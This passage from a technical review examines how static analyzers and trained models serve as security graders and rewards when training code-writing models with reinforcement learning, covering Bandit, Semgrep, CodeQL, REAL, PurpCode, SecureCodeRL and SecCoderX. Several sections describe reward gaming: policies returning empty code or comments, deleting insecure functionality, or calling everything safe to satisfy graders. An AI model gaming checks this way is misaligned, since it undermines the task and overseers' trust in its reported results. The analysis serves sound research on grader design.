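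Alternatively, the author can supply a whole repository, so that the policy and the grader can find the callers. This is closer to a programmer's real work, but errors in the call graph can then affect the reward. If the grader drops any finding that has no path from an entry point, a policy that calls C through a dictionary, as in the `ACTIONS` example, could earn the same security reward as one that fixes C. If the other programs in its group call C directly, GRPO makes the dictionary version more likely. Counting "no path found" as unknown instead of secure removes that incentive.

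### Detectors trained with the surrounding code

Two teams have used reinforcement learning to teach small open models to look beyond a single function when checking C and C++ code for vulnerabilities. Such a detector could serve as a security grader, though neither team used its detector to train a model that writes code. Both teams tested their models on pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. A pair counts as correct only if the model judges both versions correctly, so a model that flags everything scores zero.

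In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model access to a Joern graph of the whole project. The model can ask for a function's callers, the functions it calls, or the path of a value. It then reports a verdict, a CWE number and the points in the graph that it relies on as evidence. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, first produced example investigations for it to imitate. GRPO followed, with the reward

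$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{CWE}} .$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{CWE}}$ applies only to vulnerable functions that the model has flagged, and gives half credit for a CWE type directly above or below the right one in MITRE's hierarchy. $R_{\text{evidence}}$ compares the points the small model cites with those the larger model cited. If the larger model cited four points and the small model cites five, three of which match, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and their harmonic mean is about 0.67. With the right verdict and CWE type, the total reward is then about 0.93. A correct guess that gets no credit for evidence or CWE type receives 0.6.

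| Training | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| none | 6.6% |
| imitation only | 26.4% |
| imitation, then reward for the verdict | 27.7% |
| the same, plus reward for the CWE type | 28.9% |
| the same, plus reward for the evidence | 37.8% |

Rewarding the verdict alone added little, and the resulting model flagged both versions in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward. The full reward also shortened investigations from an average of 7.6 queries after imitation to 4.3. Imitation was necessary because without it the model never sent a query, so GRPO had no investigations to compare.

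The "verifier" in the title checks only whether the model cited the same points as the larger model. It doesn't check whether those points prove anything, and a sound argument that used different evidence would lose credit. The comparison with larger models is also uneven, because Claude Opus 4.7, which judged 27.3% of pairs correctly, saw only the function's body. As a grader, the trained model would raise many false alarms. In a test with 16 safe functions for every vulnerable one, it detected two-thirds of the vulnerable functions, but only about one in nine of the functions it flagged was vulnerable.

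*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) put the context directly into the prompt. Along with each function, its 4-billion-parameter model received the functions within two steps of it in the call graph, as well as the relevant type definitions and global variables. This helps with code such as a Linux driver function that uses the result of a call without checking whether it is null. The result can be null when memory runs out, but this is visible only in the code two calls further down.

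The VULPO reward depends on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which compares each answer with the published vulnerability report and the patch. A wrong verdict scores −0.4, while a correct one scores 0.4, plus up to 0.2 for pointing to the right code and up to 0.4 for explaining the cause. Training gives extra weight to vulnerable functions and to cases that the model being trained usually gets wrong.

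The model judged 7.45% of pairs correctly before training, 14.95% after imitation, and 22.60% after reinforcement learning. The final score is about level with the 22.50% of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model roughly 150 times larger. It isn't comparable with the 37.8% above, because VULPO's test used different data and required the model to identify the right vulnerability. The trained model still labelled both versions as not vulnerable in 66% of pairs.

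Simpler rewards did worse here too. In an early experiment, rewarding only the verdict made the model perform worse than it had after imitation training. Rewarding the exact CWE number led it to call everything safe, because "safe" is easier to get right than a specific number.

Using a model as the judge could have inflated the results, but the checks were reassuring. People agreed with the judge on 399 of 400 decisions, and a second judge, not used in training, gave a final score of 22.32%. However, the judge needs a published report and a patch, so it can't grade a program that a policy has just written.

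All the models that VULPO compared by type of weakness did poorly on improper access control. The fault there is usually a missing permission check, and finding it requires working out who should have had permission. That information may be missing even from the functions that call the code.

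## Static analyzers as security graders and rewards

Developers who need security verdicts on thousands of programs mostly run an existing static analyzer. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine studies of secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used a static analyzer to evaluate the code, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

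### How Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL reach a verdict

Bandit is an open-source checker for Python. It parses a file into a syntax tree and runs a list of small checks on the tree's nodes. One check concerns calls that start another program:

```python
subprocess.run("ls " + folder, shell=True)
```

The syntax tree contains a call to `subprocess.run` with `shell` set to `True`, so Bandit raises an alert. It rates the alert as severe because the command is not a fixed string. It doesn't trace where `folder` comes from.

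A Semgrep rule looks like the code it is meant to match. A rule for the fault in version C of the file-reading function, which has no path check, could use this pattern:

```yaml
pattern: open(os.path.join($FOLDER, $NAME), ...)
```

`$FOLDER` and `$NAME` stand for any expression, and the three dots for any further arguments. The pattern matches C, which joins the path and opens it in one line. It misses the same function if the programmer stores the joined path in a variable and opens it on the next line. A rule author can add a second pattern for this case, and Semgrep can also follow values to some extent. Still, each rule covers only the forms its author thought of.

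CodeQL, from GitHub, first stores the program in a database, with tables of its functions, calls and assignments. A query then searches this database, often using taint analysis to find a path from outside data to a dangerous operation. The three tools would therefore treat C differently:

| Tool | C on its own | C in the nightly job | C behind the web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit's standard checks | no alert | no alert | no alert |
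| Semgrep with the pattern above | alert | alert | alert |
| CodeQL's standard path query | no alert | no alert | alert |

Bandit has no check for this fault. Semgrep raises the same alert whatever the caller, and only CodeQL's verdict depends on the caller. But many benchmarks and training tasks require only a single function, so the code contains no web request that CodeQL could treat as the source of outside data.

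Deeper analysis takes longer per program. As a rough guide, Bandit checks a short file in a fraction of a second, Semgrep takes longer because it loads its rules each time it starts, and CodeQL must build its database before running any query. Lunghi and colleagues ruled out CodeQL for their experiments because they needed a result after every line of code. Semgrep also slowed generation when it checked each line. On one of their benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash normally wrote a program in about 2 seconds, but with Semgrep it took 9.6 times as long while producing only 1.7 times as much text. Some of the delay came from restarting the model after each alert.

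Starting the analyzer takes most of the time in a small check, so developers can save a lot of time by checking programs together. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) found in *PurpCode* that starting an analyzer separately for every program slowed training unacceptably. They packed many programs into each request, as if they were files in one repository, and Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru then checked thousands of programs in less than a minute, or at most a few hundredths of a second each.

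### Agreement with human labels

An analyzer can report a plausible share of secure programs while being wrong about many of them. Firouzi and Ghafari showed this with 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written, criticized and revised, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targets one type of weakness, and a reviewer labelled every program as having that weakness or not. A second reviewer independently labelled one program per task, and the two agreed closely (kappa 0.94). Agreement was far higher than between the two experts in Lunghi and colleagues' study, probably because these reviewers only had to look for one named weakness.

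| Grader | Programs called secure | Detection rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 61% | | |
| Semgrep | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 80% | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep and CodeQL both flag | | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep's total of 60% is close to the reviewers' 61% because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Its detection rate, the share of insecure programs that it flags, implies that it missed about 190 of them, and it wrongly flagged about 210 secure programs. Some of those false alarms may be real weaknesses of another type, which the reviewers did not label.

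Firouzi and Ghafari report that, on individual programs, Semgrep matched the human label 65% of the time and CodeQL 61%. Labeling every program secure would also have matched 61% of the time. The reported figures for the two analyzers are uncertain, because the detection rates and precision in the table imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which reverses their order. By either set of figures, the analyzers do little better than labeling every program secure.

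One program that neither tool flagged was supposed to redirect visitors only to `example.com`. It checked the address with a text pattern that accepts `https://example.com@evil.com`. Browsers treat the text before the `@` as a user name, so this address leads to `evil.com`. The check is of the right kind and in the right place, so finding the fault requires knowing how browsers read addresses.

A smaller comparison found even more misses. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) inspected by hand 44 programs written by Mistral-7B after fine-tuning with SVEN, a method meant to make the model's code more secure. Their published counts cover 42 of the programs, 21 of them vulnerable. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21, Bandit missed 18, and Bearer, a third static analyzer, missed 12. CodeQL raised no false alarms, while Bandit raised two and Bearer six.

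Another example from the same study suggests why CodeQL found so little. The task asks for a function that runs "the provided backup shell script" and logs the result. The model's function passes its `script_name` argument to the `bash` command, which Dai and colleagues count as command injection. CodeQL raises no alert, because the function has no caller and so nothing in the program marks `script_name` as outside data. The task requires running the named script, which is dangerous only if an untrusted person can choose the name, so the human label also depends on that assumption.

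The choice of analyzer can change an experiment's conclusion. On 1,140 Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench, one 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote secure code 99% of the time according to CodeQL, 75% according to Bandit and 65% according to Bearer. PromSec, a method that rewrites prompts to make a model's code more secure, improved the security of two models' code according to Bandit but reduced it according to Bearer.

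Removing a program's functionality can also raise its score. PromSec turned 63 of DeepSeek-Coder's working but insecure programs into programs that passed all three analyzers but failed their tests. In 92% of these cases, it had simply removed the insecure code. These programs are like version E, which always returns an empty string.

Researchers still rely on single analyzers. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses only CodeQL to judge which programs are secure in its main security results. Its security ratio leaves out duplicates and programs that don't compile, so it isn't the share of secure programs in the model's full output. The study measures correctness separately, mostly on other tasks.

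### Independent checks on three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues compared analyzers with security checks that don't use an analyzer, on three Python benchmarks that differ in how well alerts fit the tasks. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests, and analyzers rarely flag its solutions. The 84 tasks from BaxBench, the web application benchmark, use scripts that attack the running server. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, selected because Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution, so it should suit the analyzers best. A language model judges the security of RiskyPy solutions.

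The study used two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The next table covers the working programs that DeepSeek wrote without feedback. A program counts as flagged if Bandit or Semgrep raised an alert. The false alarm rate is the share of secure programs that were flagged, calculated from the totals that Lunghi and colleagues report.

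| Benchmark | All programs: insecure | Flagged programs: insecure | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86.1% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the insecure programs across the three models, so a model that perfectly repaired every flagged program would leave more than 94% of the insecure ones unchanged. On RiskyPy, they caught nearly all the insecure programs, but only because they flagged nearly all the programs.

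An alert is useful to a developer only if insecure programs trigger it more often than secure ones. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's secure programs triggered alerts slightly more often than its insecure ones. Alerts on the Qwen models' programs were somewhat more informative, although the smaller model produced only 12 working applications.

### Alerts as feedback while a model writes

Lunghi and colleagues then tested whether the alerts helped the models write safer code. They did not train the models. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the unfinished program after each line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The system can go back up to five times. A second method, Comment, puts the alert into the code as a comment saying the model will avoid the problem.

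For comparison, they ran three methods that revise finished programs. FDSP gives the model an analyzer's report and asks for several candidate repairs. PromSec uses Bandit only to score its rewrites and decide when to stop. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own program without an analyzer. The results for DeepSeek on RiskyPy depend greatly on the measure. The last column gives the amount of text the model produced, relative to writing the program once.

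| Method | Works, no alerts | Works, judged secure | Text produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10.0% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 22.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 57.1% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 53.9% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 58.4% | 61.6% | 8.5 |
| PromSec | 8.2% | 44.7% | 24.1 |
| Self-Refine | 26.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 |

The middle column shows the functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks whose program both works and passes an independent security check. Steering improved the results by 47 points on the analyzers' own measure and by about 12 on the independent one. Comment more than doubled the share of working programs without alerts, but fewer of its programs than before were both working and secure.

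On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons (Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP, each on three models). The functional-and-secure rate, the independent measure, rose significantly in only two, Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek. This measure is imperfect, since the judge agreed with each of two human experts on less than three-quarters of the programs. But a noisy judge alone would not explain why the Qwen models' rates barely moved or fell. With Steering, for example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of working programs without alerts rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while its functional-and-secure rate fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

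Self-Refine raised DeepSeek's rate by 11 points without an analyzer, so much of the gain in the two positive results may come from giving a capable model another chance to think about security. Steering's main advantage over Self-Refine was that it used less than a tenth of the text. Steering's recommended fixes also depended on GPT-5.2, which had written one for each rule in advance. Comment, which used only the analyzer's messages, brought no gain.

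Analyzer feedback hurt results on BaxBench, where models removed a required network binding in 79 of 83 cases after Semgrep warned against it, and two of the three models never kept it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that Semgrep flagged fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that were successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that still worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both functional and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

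The result depends on the rule as well as the model. Of Semgrep's 225 rules, only 11 interrupted Steering. One concerns Python's standard XML parser, which a malicious document can exploit, for example by making it use up the machine's memory. The `defusedxml` package offers safer versions of the same functions, so the repair is a local substitution. In the 99 cases where this rule fired, DeepSeek made a working but insecure program secure in 30 cases and broke it in two cases. The larger Qwen model made the program secure in nine cases and broke it in six.

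Other repairs require more redesign. A program that uses Python's `eval` to calculate a user's formula also lets that user run arbitrary code, and removing `eval` means writing a small formula parser. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. These counts include repeated runs of the same tasks, so they are less certain than their size suggests, but the difference between the models is large. A third rule, against starting programs through the system shell, did more harm than good for all three models.

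### REAL: an analyzer and unit tests

Turning an analyzer into a reward takes little extra work, because the trainer only has to convert "no alerts" into a number. The first of three such systems is REAL, from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Its reward is

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}} .$$

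Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyzer finds no problem and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of unit tests passed. The system averages the two ($\alpha = 0.5$). A program that doesn't run receives −1.

Yao and colleagues found CodeQL ineffective on their tasks and wrote their own detector for 18 CWE types, which uses taint analysis and deliberately errs toward flagging too much. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters using proximal policy optimization. The SecCodePLT+ dataset has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks covering many kinds of weakness, and SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks about database queries. On a third dataset, unrelated to security, the models were rewarded for tidy code, such as correct type annotations.

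SQL injection, the weakness behind SafeSQL, happens when a program pastes a user's text into a database command, which lets an attacker write text that changes the command. The usual repair is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the text to the database separately.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent. "Clean" means that REAL's detector found nothing.

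| Reward in training | SecCodePLT+: works | clean | both | SafeSQL: works | clean | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Tests only | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Detector only | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Both | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

On SafeSQL, training on tests alone made the model's queries work more often, but clean programs almost disappeared. The tests don't include an attack, so they don't reward the model for keeping its parameterized queries. Adding the detector to the reward restored them with almost no loss of function.

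Training on the detector alone has the opposite weakness. In an early experiment on another dataset, the model learned to return empty programs or comments, which contain nothing for an analyzer to flag. CompCoder's reward for compiling had created the same incentive.

The "clean" figures need more caution than the "works" figures because the detector that supplied the reward also graded the test tasks. They are evidence that the model learned to satisfy the detector on new tasks, but they don't measure how many of the programs were secure. The same problem affects a comparison in which Yao and colleagues based the reward on security tests instead of the detector. The model trained with the detector got a combined score of 61.6% on SecCodePLT+ and the one trained with security tests got 31.7%, but the detector decided both scores.

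Another result suggests that the detector's standard for secure code differs from the dataset's. A 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned with supervision on the dataset's safe solutions. Of the programs it wrote, 86.6% worked, but the detector accepted only 51.2% of its programs. The model may have imitated the solutions imperfectly, or the detector may flag code labeled safe in the dataset.

### PurpCode: an analyzer for the security tasks

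PurpCode trains open Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to reason about security before they write code. In the first stage, the models learn from example answers that work through the relevant security rules, and CodeGuru checks the code in these examples. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 143,000 prompts. About 78,000 of them are meant to elicit vulnerable code. The rest include ordinary programming tasks with tests, questions about security, and requests for help with attacks.

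A plain reward of 0 or 1 caused trouble here too, because the model learned that writing no code is always "secure". Liu and colleagues therefore changed the reward for the security tasks:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer contains code and CodeGuru finds no problem} \\ 0.8 & \text{if the model refuses and writes no code} \\ 0 & \text{if CodeGuru finds a problem.} \end{cases}$$

A refusal still receives most of the reward because some of the requests are malicious. The ordinary programming tasks have a separate reward, which is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

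The two designs would score the file-reading versions differently. Suppose the analyzer flags only C, and REAL's tests are the two ordinary tests from earlier, one for a whole file and one for a missing file. B passes only the missing-file test.

| Program | REAL | PurpCode, as a security task |
|---|---|---|
| B: returns only the first line | 0.75 | 1 |
| C: works but leaks files | 0.5 | 0 |
| D: works and rejects outside names | 1 | 1 |
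| E: always returns an empty string | 0.5 | 1 |

PurpCode runs no tests on its security tasks, so B, D and E all earn full reward. It relies on the ordinary programming tasks to keep the model competent. The scores for the 14-billion-parameter model suggest that this mostly worked:

| Benchmark | What decides the score | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure code | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 76.6% |
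| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+ | tests of function only | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+ | tests of function only | 68.5% | 66.4% |

CodeLMSec is the more interesting of the first two benchmarks because its grader, CodeQL, played no part in the reward. The improvement on it shows that the model learned more than CodeGuru's rules. But different analyzers often target the same well-known patterns, and CodeLMSec doesn't check whether the code works. CWEval requires a program to be both working and secure, and the gain there was only four points. Its scores move in steps of four points, which suggests 25 tasks, so the gain is probably one task.

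A model can earn a high analyzer score while getting much worse on other benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder, an older fine-tuning method, to the same model, it scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, almost the same as PurpCode. But its score fell from 48% to 20% on CWEval and from 79.9% to 48.8% on HumanEval+.

The reward for refusing did not make the model too cautious. It answered 97.9% of a set of harmless requests that sound like cyberattacks, up from 90.1%. The larger PurpCode model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.8% on CodeLMSec, compared with 64.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025. Neither comparison tests whether the code works, so the scores reflect how well each model follows an analyzer's rules more than how well it writes programs.

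The analyzer also limited what PurpCode could learn from. Liu and colleagues based the security prompts on code that other people had identified as vulnerable, keeping only the samples that CodeGuru flagged. CodeGuru flagged 1,934 of 8,005 samples (about 24%) from a public database of real vulnerabilities. Some of the others may have been harmless pieces of a vulnerable project. The rest contained weaknesses that CodeGuru did not recognize, so the training prompts excluded them.

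### SecureCodeRL: a perfect score from Bandit

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, on competition problems. They used the reward

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}} .$$

$R_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if Bandit finds nothing and drops towards 0 as it finds more. $R_{\text{func}}$ is 0 for a program that doesn't parse, 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. A program that passes $k$ of its $T$ tests gets $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$. The partial credit addresses a common failure in their data, where programs compute an answer but never print it.

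They tested four versions of the model on 20 problems each:

| Training | Programs that parse | Pass at least one test | Clean under Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, first version | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, fresh start with partial credit | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| First version continued with partial credit | 60% | 5% | 100% |

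In Sijwali and Saha's experiment, the best version passed at least one test on one of 20 problems, and Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the 80 programs. Between 40% and 85% of the programs did not parse. Bandit can't find problems in such files because it needs a syntax tree, and the pipeline counted them as clean. The scoring formula still gives a program that doesn't parse 0.4, compared with 1 for a perfect program.

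The security term was therefore the same for every program and gave the model no training signal. Sijwali and Saha say that the term did not distinguish their models, and they call the experiment a pilot. The increase in programs that parsed, from 9 to 12, is also too small to rule out chance.

The same pattern had appeared before training, in a benchmark of three larger open models. DeepSeek-Coder passed all the tests on 14.3% of problems, and 96.3% of its programs were clean. CodeLlama passed 7.6% with 99.5% clean, and StarCoder2 passed 1.3% with 99.7% clean. StarCoder2 was the weakest model but had the best security score, and only a fifth of its programs parsed. Competition problems also offer few opportunities for security faults, since a typical solution reads some numbers and prints others.

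### Where an analyzer is a good grader

Analyzers are best suited to narrow rules that can be checked from the program's text alone. In most programs, one such rule is that database queries must use parameters. A parameterized query is seldom worse than one built by pasting text together, even when no attacker can reach it, so fixing a false alarm does little harm. On SafeSQL, REAL's model learned to satisfy this rule on every test task, and its programs also worked more often than before training. Replacing an unsafe XML parser is similar. Rules for path checks or network settings depend on assumptions about the caller or the machine, and fixing a false alarm can break the program.

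Speed also matters, because a training run with eight programs per task and 100,000 tasks needs 800,000 verdicts for a single pass through the data. An analyzer that takes a few hundredths of a second per program can produce them in several hours on one machine, while human reviewers could label only a tiny sample.

An analyzer also gives the same verdict on the same code each time if its rules and settings don't change. Lunghi and colleagues used a frozen copy of Semgrep's rules, so other researchers can reproduce their alerts. Each alert names the rule and the line, which makes a bad rule easy to find. For example, someone who notices that the rule against open network bindings breaks web servers can remove it from the grader for those tasks. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such conflicts before the model sees the alert, since telling models to ignore them did not work.

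Requiring two analyzers to agree can reduce false alarms, but it also misses more vulnerable programs. When Semgrep and CodeQL both flagged a program in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for Semgrep alone. However, both flagged only 30% of the vulnerable programs. A trainer who wants few false penalties might accept that if programs without an alert count as unchecked rather than secure. In REAL, PurpCode and SecureCodeRL, however, a program without an alert earns the full security reward.

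## Trained models as security graders

Some researchers have trained a language model to grade the security of code instead of relying on an analyzer. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. Analyzers cover a fixed list of weakness types and languages, so a program without alerts can still have a weakness that the analyzer has no rule for. Thorough analyzers such as CodeQL are too slow for reinforcement learning, and the team's own run needed up to 1.2 million verdicts (24,000 tasks, ten programs per task, five passes through the data). Many analyzers also need code that compiles, particularly in C and C++, but training tasks often ask for a single function.

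The speed objection doesn't apply to every analyzer, since PurpCode got thousands of verdicts in under a minute by packing programs together. Trained models also have only a limited advantage on code fragments. They return a verdict on any fragment, but they have to guess what calls it and where its data comes from.

### Tasks made from known vulnerabilities

SecCoderX, built by Wu and colleagues, starts from public collections of real vulnerabilities. These contain vulnerable functions, their fixes and their CWE types, but not the requests that would lead a programmer to write such code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, generated these requests. It first proposed five or ten projects in which similar code might appear. It then wrote a coding task for each project, in a randomly chosen programming language, that was likely to lead a programmer to introduce the same weakness. It was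 instructed not to hint at the weakness or ask for unsafe code. This produced about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types and five languages.

One example began with a C function that reads a directory setting. Its weakness is CWE-59, in which a program follows a link to a file it should not access. Gemini turned the function into a Python task about preparing a folder for build output, a Java task about checking a deployment directory, and a JavaScript task about filtering a list of plugin folders. The Python task requires the programmer to reject any path outside the workspace. The other two don't specify who can change the paths or create links, so the attacker is undefined.

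The grader receives only the program and the CWE type that the task was meant to provoke, not the task itself, so even the Python task's explicit rule is missing from its input.

### Training the grader

The grader is a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For the supervised stage, GPT-4.1 wrote explanations for functions whose labels were already known. Each explanation describes what the function does, lists weaknesses it might have, and examines them one by one. The grader learned to reproduce about 37,000 of these, covering 144 CWE types and nine languages.

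The second stage was GRPO on R2Vul, another set of labelled functions. The grader wrote ten answers per function and received a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise. The training mostly made the grader flag more code. Averaged over four test sets, its detection rate rose from 62.92% to 81.20%, while its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) fell from 64.25% to 59.37%.

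The reward in this stage ignores the explanation, so a correct verdict is rewarded even when the reason given for it is wrong. Wu and colleagues present one such answer as a success. In their example, a TensorFlow function writes to memory at a position taken from its input. The trained grader classifies the function as vulnerable, which matches the label, but its explanation is that the write happens before the position is checked. In the printed code, the check comes first. The code does have a fault, because the check tests only the upper limit and lets negative positions through.

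### Similarity instead of tests

Wu and colleagues had no tests for their 24,000 tasks, and writing tests would have been expensive. They considered open models too unreliable to judge whether code works and commercial models too costly. So they compared each new program with the one the policy had written for the same task before training. This comparison relies on the assumptions that the original program mostly worked and that a security repair usually adds a few lines to it.

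The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}}).$$

$r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer marks its code correctly. $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the grader labels the program secure and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond that. $r_{\text{ast}}$ is the fraction of the original's syntax tree that reappears in the new program, ignoring names.

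Suppose the policy's original answer to the file-reading task was version C, which has no path check and takes six lines including the import. One short repair wraps the name in `os.path.basename`, which drops everything before the last slash. The table assumes the grader flags only C, and the similarity scores are guesses.

| Program | Lines | $r_{\text{len}}$ | $r_{\text{ast}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
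| C: leaks files | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C with `os.path.basename` | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| D: full path check | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| E: always returns an empty string | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.4 |

The short repair gets the highest reward, which is reasonable unless the reports are in subfolders. But D, which is correct, comes last because four extra lines are too many for such a short function. E gets more than three times the reward of C without reading any file. D would come last at any similarity score. When $r_{\text{len}}$ is −2, the last term of the formula subtracts more than the 2 points that a "secure" verdict adds, so the verdict lowers the reward, and lowers it further the more the program resembles the original.

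Most real tasks are longer, and once the original has eight lines, four more are within the limit. Other problems remain at any length. A repair that needs a new design, such as replacing `eval` with a formula parser, lowers the similarity score even if it works perfectly. A policy can also delete the risky quarter of a program and stay within the length limit. If the original had a bug, keeping it earns more reward than fixing it. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder passed only about 60% of the tests on one of the security benchmarks, so many originals were probably wrong.

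### Effective safety rate

The main measure for SecCoderX is the effective safety rate,

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the benchmark's checker finds program $i$ secure and 0 if not, and $f_i$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the program works. A secure program that passes half its tests therefore adds 0.5, while an insecure program adds nothing. This makes the rate more generous than the functional-and-secure rate, which gives no partial credit.

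Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with two other methods, SafeCoder and ProSec. SafeCoder is the fine-tuning method that also did badly in PurpCode's comparison, and ProSec trains a model to prefer repaired programs to vulnerable ones. The table shows the average effective safety rate on two benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | No security training | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
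| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 19.96 | 17.15 | 11.60 | 21.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 28.44 | 19.49 | 13.08 | 31.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 32.45 | 20.15 | 20.53 | 35.82 |

SecCoderX's gain of "approximately 10%" is relative to the starting rate; the absolute gain is 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The earlier methods lost 14% to 54% on the same relative scale, mainly because their programs worked less often. One result may be unfair to ProSec, because it had no official version for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the comparison used training data made for CodeLlama.

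Much of SecCoderX's gain is on CyberSecEval, a benchmark without tests, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how well each program worked. On CWEval, which runs tests, the effective safety rate fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama and rose by 3.9 and 1.4 points for the two Qwen models. The CWEval percentages are consistent with a set of 119 tasks, which would mean that the number of secure programs rose from 28 to 29 for CodeLlama, from 39 to 50 for the smaller Qwen model and from 40 to 46 for the larger one.

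Even a program that changes from insecure to secure in these counts may not have been dangerous. In one CyberSecEval task, the untrained model allocates a buffer of exactly the right size and fills it with `strcpy` and `strcat`, C functions that don't check the size of their destination. After training, it copies a fixed number of bytes instead. Wu and colleagues describe the original risk this way: the string could grow after the program measures it but before the program copies it. That would require another part of the program to change the string between the two steps, and the task includes no mention of this.

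Removing the syntax-tree similarity term from the reward lowered the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that worked by 5.55 points, but raised the effective safety rate, the study's main measure, by 0.54 points. Without the grader's verdict, the share of secure programs fell by 5.95 points, almost to its starting level, so the verdict was useful even though the grader makes many mistakes.

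### How often the grader is right

An average precision of 59.37% means little without the share of vulnerable functions in the test sets, because a grader that flags everything has a precision equal to that share. Wu and colleagues don't report the share, but it can be inferred from their figures. One test set has 870 functions from PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions. All the models' detection rates on this set correspond to whole numbers out of 435, so half the functions were vulnerable. The figures for the other three sets also fit a share of about half.

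If a share $\pi$ of the functions is vulnerable, the false alarm rate follows from the detection rate $d$ and the precision $P$:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = d \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P} .$$

| Test set | Precision | Detection rate | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 50.3% | 80.7% | 79.8% |
| SVEN | 57.9% | 84.0% | 61.0% |
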